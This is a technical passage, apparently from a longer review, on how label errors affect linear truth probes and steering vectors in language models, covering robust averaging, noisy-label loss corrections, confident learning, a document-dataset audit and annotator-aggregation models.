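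Steering data often come in pairs, with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. If a share $e$ of the pairs is swapped at random, the vector keeps its direction but shrinks to $1-2e$ of its length, as a probe direction does. Multiplying the steering strength by $1/(1-2e)$ restores the original effect, which takes 1.25 times the strength when 10% of pairs are swapped, 2.5 times at 30% and 5 times at 40%. The researcher doesn't need to know $e$, because an ordinary search for the best strength will find the right setting. But the extra strength also multiplies the vector's sampling error, so a vector estimated from few pairs will still get worse.

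Some methods happen to make this correction, so shrinkage can't affect them. Li and colleagues set the size of the push by how much activations vary along the direction, and searched for the best strength separately for each kind of direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) scales its difference-of-means truth vectors to length 1 and searches over layers and strengths. At the best settings, steering reversed the models' true/false verdicts in almost all cases, except in Qwen.

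Label errors would weaken the steering in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025), which added three times the raw difference between the true and false averages. If a third of the labels had been swapped, this would have added the clean difference only once. Marks and Tegmark's rescaling doesn't prevent the problem, because it relies on the gap between the two labelled averages, which label errors narrow.

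A classifier can also decide how strongly to steer each activation. In a test on toxic text, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) added heavy noise to the activations used to train such a classifier. The classifier's estimates settled near 0.5, so the method behaved like ordinary steering at about half strength. The noise was in the activations rather than the labels, but it again weakened the steering without changing what it steered toward.

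### Six behaviours with corrupted data

In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted steering data. They used three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and six behaviours: coordinating with other AIs, preferring immediate reward, seeking power, seeking wealth, trying to survive and resisting correction. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-of-means vector from 800 pairs and tested it on 200 others. They mainly measured how far steering raised the model's score for the answer showing the behaviour above its score for the other answer.

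They chose the steering strength once for each model and behaviour, using the clean vector, and kept it fixed as they corrupted the data. Any shortening of the vector therefore weakened the steering they measured.

Steering mostly kept working until 10 to 20% of the pairs were corrupted. Beyond 20%, swapped pairs weakened it substantially for most behaviours, while pairs of random character strings usually had little effect even at 40%. This difference makes sense because a random pair adds roughly nothing to the vector, whereas a swapped pair cancels a correct one. With 30% of pairs corrupted, we would expect the vector to keep 70% of its length if the corrupted pairs are random strings and 40% if they are swapped.

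Anderson and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Both kinds of corruption shortened the vector, though swapped pairs shortened it much more, and neither changed its angle much. They conclude from the angles that steering would be almost unaffected by swapped pairs if the strength were retuned, but they didn't test this, since they kept the strength fixed throughout.

Data that consistently expressed some other behaviour, by contrast, turned the vector toward that behaviour, and steering then usually produced it. The intended behaviour often remained fairly strong, so checking only for the intended behaviour could miss the problem. Scores on a 100-question general-knowledge test barely changed, so that test wouldn't have revealed the problem either.

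Increasing the training set from 800 to 8,068 pairs made the results vary less between runs, but the damage remained, as the algebra predicts.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) show in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* that a vector that points in the wrong direction steers badly even when all vectors are scaled to the same length. They built vectors for ten concepts from data in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. The labels were right, but topic was correlated with the concept. One standard vector, the concept's average activation minus the average over all concepts, had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. Its steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306.

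Removing the topic component brought the score back to 0.583, but that required knowing each example's topic. Xenos and colleagues' own method, which scored 0.543, doesn't need topic labels. It keeps only directions along which the target concept varies more than the other concepts do. The method could also help with a truth vector that has shifted toward some other property, if that property also varies among the comparison examples. If the property appears only in statements labelled true, the method gives no basis for removing it.

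A steering direction can be unreliable even when the labels are correct and balanced. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that for many behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Some vectors pushed the model towards answers marked "A" or "B", even though each letter had marked the desired answer equally often in the training data. An average over many inputs, such as Anderson and colleagues' main measure, can hide these reversals.

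### Averages that resist bad data

Since the steering vector is a difference between two averages, one remedy is to compute averages that bad examples can't shift so easily. This method, robust mean estimation, aims to recover the average of the good points when an unknown part of the data has been corrupted in any way.

A few points far from the rest are easy to find and discard. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) describes a harder case, in which the bad points form a tight cluster about as far from the centre as the good ones. No single bad point looks unusual, but together they can shift the average a long way, especially in high dimensions.

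The estimator that worked best for steering comes from Lee and Valiant's *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions* (2022). The original version makes a first estimate of the centre, removes a certain number of the points farthest from it and averages the rest. Anderson and colleagues describe a softer version that gives points outside the central region less weight the farther out they lie.

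If 30% of a labelled group is mislabelled, the group's average lies 30% of the way from the centre of the correctly labelled points to the centre of the mislabelled ones. Along that line, the mislabelled points are more than twice as far from the average as the correct ones, so the estimator tends to reduce their influence, which is why it helps with swapped labels. At 40%, the mislabelled points are only 1.5 times as far away, and the two kinds are harder to tell apart.

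In Anderson and colleagues' tests with swapped pairs, the Lee-Valiant estimator nearly matched the clean vector's performance, except when 40% of pairs were swapped. It restored much of the vector's lost length but barely changed its angle, so retuning the steering strength could bring much of the same benefit. With random strings, it matched the clean vector up to 30% corruption, and it changed almost nothing on uncorrupted data. It also offset most of the damage from a second behaviour whose direction was roughly opposite to the intended one.

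The repair method was less reliable when the two behaviours had similar directions. In one such case, it treated the correct examples as outliers, and the repaired vector was closer to the unwanted behaviour than the unrepaired one.

Most other robust estimators performed almost exactly like the ordinary average. Median of means, for example, splits the data into chunks, averages each one, and takes the median of those averages in every dimension. It works well against a few extreme points, but if 30% of the pairs are swapped at random, every chunk contains about 30% swapped pairs. All the chunk averages are then off by about the same amount, and so is their median.

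Quantum entropy scoring is a classical algorithm that looks for points lying far out along directions in which the data have suspiciously high variance. On the steering data it often found no outliers. Its guarantees assume that the good points are Gaussian with equal spread in every direction, and that there are many more points than dimensions. Anderson and colleagues suspect that both assumptions failed. Too few points can't be the whole explanation, because the Lee-Valiant estimator still gave only a partial repair with ten times as many pairs. Anderson and colleagues also tried taking the difference within each pair and then a robust average of those differences, but this brought no consistent improvement.

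Discarding unusual points could be risky for truth, because unusual statements are sometimes the most useful ones. In the earlier example with 1,000 statements, the points farthest from the centre of the false group are misconceptions, and those farthest from the centre of the true group are truths that few people believe. Removing the farthest fifth of each group removes all of these statements. The angle between the direction and the truth axis then grows from 35 to 45 degrees, even though every label was right.

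Trimming also helps little when the 100 misconceptions are labelled true. The unbelieved truths are now the farthest points in the "true" group, so trimming removes them first, then 70 of the misconceptions. The angle improves by only about one degree, from 48 to 47. Real activations have far more dimensions than this example, and nobody seems to have tried the Lee-Valiant estimator on truth vectors.

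### Tests on truthfulness

None of Anderson and colleagues' six behaviours was truthfulness. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Steer2Edit*, where they compared two sets of labels for the same answers. They had a language model, QwQ-32B, label 408 answers to TruthfulQA questions as truthful or not. They computed difference-of-means vectors from these labels and used them to edit the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct permanently, instead of adding a vector each time the model runs. Then they had a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, relabel all the answers and repeated the procedure with the same settings.

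| | Claude: truthful | Claude: not truthful |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ: truthful | 222 | 55 |
| QwQ: not truthful | 11 | 120 |

The two judges, QwQ and Claude, agreed on 83.8% of the answers. Before editing, the model preferred the truthful answer to a plausible false one on 40.3% of test questions. Editing raised this to 53.1% with QwQ's labels and 50.6% with Claude's. Switching from QwQ's labels to Claude's changed about a sixth of them but preserved most of the gain.

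If Claude's labels were all correct, 20% of QwQ's "truthful" labels and 8% of its "untruthful" labels would be wrong. Random errors at those rates would shorten the vector to about 72% of its length, but *Steer2Edit* scales its vectors to length 1, so they should have made little difference.

We can't tell from this result whether the errors were random, because no human checked the labels. The two judges may also share some misconceptions, and relabelling would not fix the errors these cause. The comparison slightly favours QwQ, since Sun and colleagues chose the settings using its labels. The choice of judge did affect other abilities. Average accuracy on common-sense, programming and maths questions was 65.8% before editing, 62.7% after editing with QwQ's labels and 66.3% after editing with Claude's.

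A cleaner experiment would flip known shares of the labels for true and false statements, first at random and then only on misconceptions, and retune the steering strength each time. It would need a model that can be steered reliably. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that a pilot attempt to steer with a dishonesty direction on TruthfulQA had negligible or inconsistent effects across models. When steering works that poorly, the effect of a few wrong labels would be very hard to detect.

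### A direction that steers without tracking truth

Even if steering along a direction changes a model's verdicts on truth, the labels used to find that direction may still not have captured truth, as an early experiment by Marks and Tegmark shows. They gave Llama 2 models a Spanish translation, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", and asked whether it was true or false. They added a direction to the activations when the statement was false and subtracted it when the statement was true. An effect of 0 means that the verdict didn't change, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it normally does true ones, or the reverse.

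One of the directions came from text unrelated to facts. Its "true" examples ended in the most likely next token, and its "false" examples ended in the hundredth most likely.

| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
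| Likely text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely text, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction for likely text was nearly as good at making false statements pass as true as the direction from city facts. In the 70-billion-parameter model it was better at this, but much worse at making true statements pass as false. The directions from likely text performed poorly as truth probes, however. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the steering worked because truth and likelihood are closely correlated in this test, at 0.95 on the Spanish translations. They still list the strength of the effect among their unanswered questions.

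Good classification doesn't guarantee good steering. The city probes from logistic regression and difference-of-means classified the translations about equally well, but their steering effects in the smaller model differed by a factor of about five. Adding "smaller than" statements to a training set of "larger than" statements made the probes more accurate on translations. But in the smaller model, it cut the effect of the difference-of-means direction from 0.71 to 0.26 for false statements and from 0.79 to 0.53 for true ones.

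Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that the labels captured truth. In the misconception example, the direction learned from the wrong labels still has a large truth component, so adding it would make a model favour true statements on most topics. It would also make the model favour popular beliefs, which could do harm where those beliefs are false. Raising the steering strength increases both effects.

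Ravfogel and colleagues' results may have a similar explanation. Their steering raised the probability that Llama-3-8B completed a sentence correctly after a run of false sentences. But they also built a small artificial model in which the "true" attribute of a subject is the one that appears most often with it in training, and that model also formed a linear truth direction. Steering along such a direction could restore the most familiar answer, which is usually the correct one. Negated translations would be a harder test because the true statement is usually the less likely text (the correlation is −0.89), so a vector that tracks only likelihood should push the model toward the wrong verdict.

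## Can training methods built for noisy labels repair a probe?

Training methods for noisy labels can repair much of the damage from random errors, but a simpler approach often works as well for a linear probe. A difference-of-means probe already keeps its direction under random errors, and a researcher who knows the flip rates can fix a misplaced threshold without retraining. Systematic errors are harder to correct. Most of these methods either assume that every true statement has the same chance of being mislabelled or rely on a classifier trained on the suspect labels, and neither approach works well when annotators share a misconception. Nobody seems to have tested any of these methods on truth probes, so the evidence comes from theory and from classifiers of images, documents and ordinary text.

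### Correcting the loss

Logistic regression learns by reducing a loss, which is large when the probe gives a low probability to a statement's label. If a researcher knows the flip rates, they can change the loss so that random errors cancel out on average. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, give this formula for a statement labelled true:

$$\tilde\ell(\text{true}) = \frac{(1-r_-)\,\ell(\text{true}) - r_+\,\ell(\text{false})}{1-r_+-r_-}$$

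Here $\ell(\text{true})$ and $\ell(\text{false})$ are the probe's ordinary losses under each label, and $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the flip rates of true and false statements. For a statement labelled false, the two labels and the two rates swap places. Averaged over random flips, the new loss equals the ordinary loss with the correct label. This is called the backward correction because it undoes the flips.

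In logistic regression, the formula amounts to replacing the labels 1 and 0 with

$$\frac{1-r_-}{1-r_+-r_-} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{-r_-}{1-r_+-r_-}.$$

With 20% errors in both classes, the corrected values for labels 1 and 0 are 1.33 and −0.33. A true statement gets 1.33 four times out of five and −0.33 the rest of the time, which averages to 1.

The forward correction leaves the labels alone and adds the flips to the probe's prediction. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, developed it for deep networks. For a logistic regression probe, it is

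$$q = (1-r_+)\,p + r_-\,(1-p), \qquad p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the statement is true and $q$ is the probability that an annotator labels it true. Training fits $q$ to the noisy labels. Afterwards the researcher discards $q$ and uses $p$.

The forward and backward corrections handle an obvious labelling error very differently. Suppose "The city of Lyon is in France" is labelled false, the probe's estimate $p$ is 0.99, and both flip rates are 20%. In ordinary logistic regression, this statement pushes the weights away from "true" with a strength of 0.99. The forward correction reduces that to about 0.03, so the wrong label hardly matters. The backward correction raises it to 1.32 and relies on correctly labelled statements to cancel the push, which works in a large dataset but adds a lot of sampling error in a small one. Natarajan and colleagues' error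 bound grows in proportion to $1/(1-r_+-r_-)$, so the number of statements needed to keep the same bound grows with roughly the square of that factor. When the flip rates are equal, the square is the earlier factor $1/(1-2r)^2$.

### What the correction buys a linear probe

Both corrections need regularisation because neither prevents a probe from memorising wrong labels. With only about a thousand statements, a linear probe can still fit every label, and the forward loss is lowest when it does. The backward loss is worse here because no probability can reach its target of 1.33, so the loss keeps falling as the weights grow.

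With plenty of data, the probe's direction is usually sound, so the corrections mainly repair its threshold and probabilities. Natarajan and colleagues prove that the best possible classifier for the noisy labels differs from the best one for the correct labels only in its threshold. With the annotators who mark 40% of true statements as false and never make the opposite mistake, a statement with an even chance of being true has a 30% chance of being labelled "true". The researcher can therefore keep the ordinary probe and call a statement true whenever its estimated chance of that label exceeds 30%. Another option is to retrain the probe, giving mistakes a weight of 0.7 on statements labelled true and 0.3 on statements labelled false.

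At the error rates that audits usually find, there is little to correct. For the earlier exam questions, where 6% of the answer keys are wrong, the best cut-off moves from 50% to 48%.

Patrini and colleagues found similar results on text when they trained networks to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. When they flipped 10% of the labels, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.6%, and the forward correction with the true flip rates raised it to 85.3%. When they flipped 40% of one class and 5% of the other, accuracy fell to 58.1%, and the correction raised it to 80.9%. These networks learned their own representations from the noisy labels, so the gains for a probe on fixed activations could be smaller.

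### Where do the flip rates come from?

Researchers rarely know the flip rates. Patrini and colleagues estimate them from the noisy labels alone, assuming that some examples are so clear that their true class is certain. They first train an ordinary classifier and find the examples it most confidently labels as, for instance, positive. If the classifier gives these an 80% chance of the label "positive", the other 20% must come from label errors. In most experiments they used the example at the 97th percentile of confidence instead of the most confident one.

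This could easily go wrong with a truth probe. A probe that has memorised its labels gives probabilities near 0 and 1, which would suggest that none of the labels are wrong. Using held-out statements avoids that problem, but a logistic regression probe still can't level off at 80%, because its predicted probability keeps rising toward 1 along the probe direction. It would be safer to take the highest-scoring held-out statements and count how many are labelled false. A weak probe will still overestimate the flip rate, because some of its top-scoring statements really are false. And if annotators make fewer mistakes on easy statements, the estimated flip rate will be too low for the hard ones.

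A bad estimate of the flip rates can remove the whole benefit of correction. In one of Patrini and colleagues' tests, certain handwritten digits had a 60% chance of getting the label of a similar digit. Accuracy was 53.0% without correction, 97.3% with the true flip rates and 64.9% with estimated ones. For images in 100 classes, correction with the true rates raised accuracy from 17.1% to 68.4%, but correction with estimated rates lowered it to 15.9%. The estimates were better for film reviews, which had only two classes, and one of the two networks lost almost no accuracy when it used them instead of the true rates.

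The researcher also needs the right error rate for each class, not just the right total. Suppose the annotators above mislabel 40% of true statements and no false ones, but the researcher assumes they mislabel 20% of each. The cut-off then goes back to 50%, and the correction doesn't improve the threshold.

Overestimating the flip rates can also make the probe learn too little from correct labels. The forward correction reduces the influence of any label that strongly contradicts the probe, whether or not the label is wrong. If the probe has drifted toward popular belief, these labels include the correct "false" labels on common misconceptions. The correction would then reduce the influence of the statements that best separate truth from belief.

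Natarajan and colleagues choose the noise rates by cross-validation, as one would choose a penalty strength, rather than estimating them separately. When the validation labels are noisy, cross-validation can favor probes that copy the annotators' mistakes.

### When the average flip rate is right but the errors are systematic

In the earlier example with 1,000 statements, annotators label all 100 misconceptions true and get everything else right. The flip rates are therefore 0 for true statements and 20% for false ones. Given those exact rates, the backward correction assigns a target of 1 to every statement labelled true and −0.25 to every statement labelled false, so it still pulls the misconceptions toward "true" as strongly as the true statements. The forward correction also fails, because a linear boundary can separate these labels perfectly and the lowest loss still comes from fitting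 them all.

A correction could work if the researcher knew the flip rates of different groups of statements. Suppose annotators mislabel 60 of the 100 misconceptions, so a misconception has a 60% chance of the label "true". Averaged over all 500 false statements, the flip rate is 12%. Correcting with that average gives a misconception a probability of $(0.6-0.12)/0.88$, or about 55%, and the verdict is still "true". Correcting with the group's own rate gives

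$$\frac{0.6-0.6}{1-0.6} = 0,$$

which is right. But the researcher has to know which statements are widely believed, and needs checked labels for some of them. If the annotators mislabel all 100 misconceptions, the denominator is zero. Every widely believed statement then has the label "true", and no formula can recover a difference that the labels don't contain.

### A loss that random errors don't disturb

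Instead of correcting for the flip rates, a researcher can pick a loss for which they don't matter. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, propose the "unhinged" loss

$$\ell(s, y) = 1 - y\,s,$$

where $s = w \cdot h$ is the score and $y$ is +1 for a statement labelled true and −1 for one labelled false. Whatever the score, the losses under the two labels add up to 2. If labels flip with probability $r$, the expected loss is therefore

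$$(1-r)\,\ell(s,y) + r\,\ell(s,-y) = (1-2r)\,\ell(s,y) + 2r.$$

The flips shrink the loss and add a constant, but neither change affects which weights are best. Up to scaling and shifting, the unhinged loss is the only convex loss with this property (a convex loss has no false minimum where training can get stuck). Researchers are still building losses around the same symmetry for deep networks, as in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026).

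Without a penalty, the unhinged loss would fall forever as the weights grew. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, the best weights are

$$w = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\text{average of } y\,h = \frac{\mu^+ - \mu^-}{2\lambda}$$

when true and false statements are equally common. This is the difference-of-means direction. A researcher who uses that probe has, without doing anything special, already adopted the noise-tolerant loss. There is also nothing to tune on noisy validation labels, because $\lambda$ changes only the length of the direction.

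Van Rooyen and colleagues cover only equal flip rates, but subtracting the overall average activation first, as Poulis and colleagues do, extends the result to unequal rates. The average of $y\,h$ is then proportional to $\mu^+ - \mu^-$ even when the classes differ in size, and unequal flip rates only rescale it. Least squares is also robust, because it multiplies this average by a matrix computed from the activations alone, so label errors don't affect the matrix.

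Ordinary logistic regression has no such guarantee. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, studied boosting, which combines many simple rules into one classifier. For a broad class of convex losses and any rate of random label errors above zero, they construct a small dataset on which boosting reaches perfect accuracy when trained on clean labels but at most 50% when trained on noisy ones. Linear classifiers trained with such losses, including logistic regression, also fail on this construction.

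The dataset has three kinds of point, all of them positive. One kind lies far from the boundary, and the other two lie close to it on different sides of the horizontal axis. With clean labels, a large horizontal weight classifies everything correctly. Once some labels are flipped, a large horizontal weight produces a high loss, because each mislabelled distant point adds a loss that grows with its distance. Training therefore produces a smaller horizontal weight and a relatively large vertical one, which together misclassify half of the data.

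The classifier in this example fails only if it has no offset $b$, since an offset would let it call every point positive. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) argue in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* that the restriction to linear classifiers causes the failure, not the convex loss. Truth probes are usually linear, so the problem can still affect them. But the example is a worst case, and logistic regression keeps its direction when the activations are Gaussian with a shared covariance. A strong enough penalty on the weights also restores robustness, which van Rooyen and colleagues prove for every smooth loss in Long and Servedio's class. Stopping training early has a similar effect, because the first step from zero weights points along the difference of means when the classes are balanced.

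Training for robustness to label noise can reduce accuracy when most labels are correct. On one standard dataset with clean labels, the unhinged classifier had an error rate of 19%, while a classifier trained with the hinge loss, the usual loss for support vector machines, had an error rate of 5%. With 10% of labels flipped, the hinge classifier's error rate was 15%, still lower than the unhinged classifier's. It became the higher of the two only when 20% were flipped. A truth probe trained on well-checked facts may therefore do better with logistic regression and a moderate penalty.

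None of this protects against shared misconceptions, which still turn the difference-of-means direction toward popular belief.

### Finding and removing suspect labels

Another family of methods tries to find the wrong labels and delete them. The best known is the one that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) describe in *Confident Learning*, which later supplied the suspects for the audit of ten popular datasets. It needs only the labels and a classifier's predictions, so it would work with a truth probe. Here are ten statements with invented probabilities:

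| Statement | Label | Probe's probability of "true" | Label correct? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | 0.95 | Yes | No |
| Madrid is in Spain | true | 0.90 | Yes | No |
| Male platypuses are venomous | true | 0.55 | Yes | No |
| Quito is in Norway | true | 0.10 | No | Yes |
| Humans use only ten per cent of their brains | true | 0.90 | No | No |
| Lyon is in France | false | 0.90 | No | Yes |
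| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | false | 0.75 | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | false | 0.05 | Yes | No |
| Madrid is in Peru | false | 0.10 | Yes | No |
| Oslo is in Chile | false | 0.10 | Yes | No |

1. The probabilities must come from probes that didn't train on the statement in question. The researcher splits the data into, say, four parts and scores each part with a probe trained on the other three.
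2. Each label gets its own threshold, which is the probe's average confidence in that label among the statements that carry it. The five statements labelled true have an average probability of 0.68. For the five labelled false, the average probability of "false" is 0.62.
3. A label is suspect if the probe's confidence in the opposite label reaches that label's threshold. "Quito is in Norway" is suspect because its probability of "false" is 0.90. The platypus statement reaches neither threshold, so the method doesn't count it either way.
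4. The counts give estimates of the flip rates. Here they come to 35% for true statements and 29% for false ones, while the real rates are 25% and 33%.
5. The researcher deletes the suspects and retrains, giving extra weight to the class that lost more statements.

The separate thresholds for each class help when a probe is generally more confident about one class. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds all the wrong labels, and no correct ones, if labeling errors depend only on the true class and the classifier's probabilities are close enough to ideal.

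In the table, the method finds both careless slips. But it misses the brain myth, because the probe agrees with the annotators, and it flags the Great Wall statement, whose label is right. Deleting the flagged statements leaves a dataset in which the only misconception is labelled true. In the earlier example, adding correctly labelled misconceptions repaired the probe, so removing one here could make a probe worse at telling truth from belief.

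A simpler approach is to sort held-out statements by loss and check those with the highest loss by hand. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, did this with fine-tuned language models and found that adding confident learning improved the results little or not at all. They also compared artificial errors with human ones, which they took from disagreements between annotators. Randomly flipped labels were easy to spot by their high losses, but human errors were harder to find because their losses overlapped heavily with those of correct labels.

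Human errors also did more damage than random ones. In tagging words in tweets by part of speech, models trained with up to 20% of labels randomly flipped stayed accurate on clean test labels. With human errors, accuracy on those clean labels fell steadily as the error rate rose. On the harder kinds of human error, accuracy appeared to rise when measured on equally noisy test labels, because the models were learning the annotators' mistakes.

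A researcher could also keep every statement but replace its label with a blend of the original label and the classifier's own prediction. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls this label refurbishment. It made little difference in Patrini and colleagues' hardest film-review test, where two versions reached 57.8% and 59.0%, against 58.1% for ordinary training. With a shared misconception, the label and the prediction already agree, so blending them changes nothing.

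### The RVL-CDIP audit

The clearest failure of automatic error detection comes from RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Each page belongs to one of 16 categories, such as letter, memo or invoice. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, had seven student volunteers check every page over about two years, and a project lead reviewed every label they rejected or doubted. They found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong, including 31% of those in the letter category. The errors had a pattern, with memos making up 84% of the pages that moved out of "letter".

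Larson and Leach then ran confident learning on the 40,000 test pages, using predictions from eleven models trained on the original labels. By the review's count, 11.8% of these pages had a wrong or doubtful label. The confident learning estimates ranged from 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the model. The method flagged only 10.5% to 22.8% of the bad labels, and roughly half of its flags were false alarms.

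The most accurate model found the fewest errors. Its accuracy was measured against the original labels, so it scored well partly by predicting their mistakes. Larson and Leach explain the failure in the same way: these tools assume that errors are rare, but here the errors were frequent and ran in the same direction throughout the data, so the models learned the wrong convention and became confident in it. Flagging every page where a model disagreed with the label found more of the bad labels, but only 23.5% to 38.4% of them.

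Duplicates may also have contributed. About 35% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data, and a model can be confident about a wrong label because it has memorised a copy. RVL-CDIP's lack of published category definitions may have contributed too. Larson and Leach wrote their own by studying the pages, so some of the "errors" are closer to disagreements about what counts as a letter.

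About half of the wrong labels were on pages that fit none of the 16 categories, much as a statement about an invented city fits neither "true" nor "false". Confident learning was no better at finding these. In principle it should cope with them, because it doesn't count a page toward any category when the model is unsure, but this also means it doesn't flag the page.

The audit concerns trained document classifiers, not linear probes. A probe on frozen activations has fewer ways to learn an arbitrary convention such as filing memos under letters. But popular belief isn't arbitrary, and a language model may well represent it already. Mallen and colleagues' probes learned Bob's wrong rule, and a tool that relied on the probes' confidence would have treated his labels as correct.

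### Starting from labels that someone has checked

A trusted set is a small set of examples with carefully checked labels. It can supply the flip rates, reset the threshold or train the probe directly. Patrini and colleagues had such a set for a million clothing photographs with unreliable labels, of which 50,000 also had checked ones:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 noisy labels, ordinary loss | 68.9% |
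| 1,000,000 noisy labels, forward correction | 69.8% |
| 50,000 checked labels only | 75.2% |
| Forward correction first, then the 50,000 checked labels | 80.4% |

Knowing the flip rates added less than one percentage point. Training on the checked labels alone worked better than training on the noisy ones, although there were a twentieth as many, and using both worked better still. Patrini and colleagues didn't have time to try ordinary training followed by training on the checked labels, so the correction may have contributed little to the gain from using both.

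A researcher could train a truth probe the same way, by fitting a direction to the noisy labels and then continuing training on the trusted set with a penalty for moving far from that direction. The noisy labels would reduce sampling error, and the trusted ones would reduce bias. But the trusted set can correct only the kinds of mistakes it covers, so checked facts about cities wouldn't help with misconceptions.

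### Recent work on language models

Most recent studies of noisy labels in language models train the whole model or a large part of it. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained three models to classify reviews as positive or negative after flipping some of the labels. With 40% of the labels flipped, the accuracy of Qwen2-0.5B fell from 94% to 58%, and that of the larger Llama-2-7B fell from 94% to 85%. The wrong labels also changed the models' activations, mostly in the layers that carry information about the task. Training a truth probe can't change the activations, because the language model stays frozen. Bad labels can make the probe less accurate, but they don't remove any truth signal in the activations, so a better probe could still find it.

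Freezing the model also rules out some remedies. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems, some of which had wrong answer keys. Early in training, the models got better even at the problems with wrong keys, because what they learned from the other problems carried over. Their method therefore replaces a key with the model's most common answer once that answer has stayed the same and become more frequent over several rounds. This raised average scores on maths tests by nearly four points. With half the keys replaced by strings the model would never produce, the average rose from 36.1 to 44.9.

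A frozen model doesn't improve while a probe trains, so there is no trend of improvement to watch. The researcher could still ask the model each question several times and relabel statements by its most common answer. That would fix slips on topics the model knows, but it would also add the model's misconceptions to the labels.

### Which method suits which error?

| Method | Random errors | Systematic errors |
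|---|---|---|
| Loss correction | Repairs the threshold and probabilities if the flip rates are right | Needs separate flip rates for each group, and labels that vary within the group |
| Difference-of-means or a strong penalty | Keeps the direction, at some cost in accuracy when labels are clean | The direction still turns |
| Removing suspect labels | Finds many errors if they are rare and the probe is good | Misses errors that the probe has learned, and may delete correct labels |
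| Trusted set | Supplies flip rates and a threshold | Can correct the direction if it covers what annotators get wrong |

If the label errors are random, it is sensible to start with a difference-of-means probe or well-regularised logistic regression, then set the threshold using a few checked labels. More elaborate corrections become worthwhile when flip rates are high and very unequal. If the errors may be systematic, checked labels on likely misconceptions help more than any change to the loss. The robust averages that helped with steering vectors don't remove the need for these labels, because they too can discard the unusual statements that matter most.

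None of these methods can settle a contested claim, because a flip rate is undefined without an agreed true label. Confident learning would still flag such a claim whenever the probe confidently disagreed with its label. Deleting the flagged claims would make the dataset agree more closely with the probe's existing predictions.

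## Can the true label be recovered from annotators who disagree?

The true label can often be recovered if annotators err independently and most of them do better than chance. A statistical model can then estimate each annotator's reliability from the pattern of agreement alone. This method fails when annotators share a misconception, because it treats their agreement as evidence of reliability. For contested claims, there is no single true label to recover, and the disagreement is worth keeping. Nobody seems to have trained a truth probe on labels recovered this way, so the evidence comes from medical images, crowdsourced text and language models used as judges.

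### Estimating truth and reliability together

Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, and true and false statements are equally common. The best annotator marks a statement true and the other two mark it false. The "true" vote multiplies the odds that the statement is true by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and each "false" vote multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. The odds are therefore

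$$9 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 = 4,$$

so the statement is true with probability 0.8, even though the majority called it false.

This calculation requires the annotators' accuracies, which researchers rarely know. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced the same problem with patient records, where nobody could observe a patient's "true" response. Their latent-truth model treats every true label as unknown and gives each annotator a table of error rates. For true/false labels, the table contains two independent numbers, the chance $\alpha_j$ that annotator $j$ marks a true statement "true" and the chance $\beta_j$ that they mark a false one "false".

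Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, give the procedure for this case. Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if annotator $j$ marked statement $i$ true and 0 otherwise, and let $t_i$ be the current estimate of the probability that the statement is true. At the start, $t_i$ is just the share of annotators who voted "true". Two steps then alternate:

1. Grade the annotators against the current estimates:

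$$\alpha_j = \frac{\sum_i t_i\,y_{ij}}{\sum_i t_i}, \qquad \beta_j = \frac{\sum_i (1-t_i)(1-y_{ij})}{\sum_i (1-t_i)}.$$

2. Recompute each $t_i$ from the new tables, as in the three-annotator example. The prior odds come from the average of all the $t_i$. A "true" vote multiplies them by $\alpha_j/(1-\beta_j)$ and a "false" vote by $(1-\alpha_j)/\beta_j$.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Statisticians call this the EM algorithm, for expectation-maximization.

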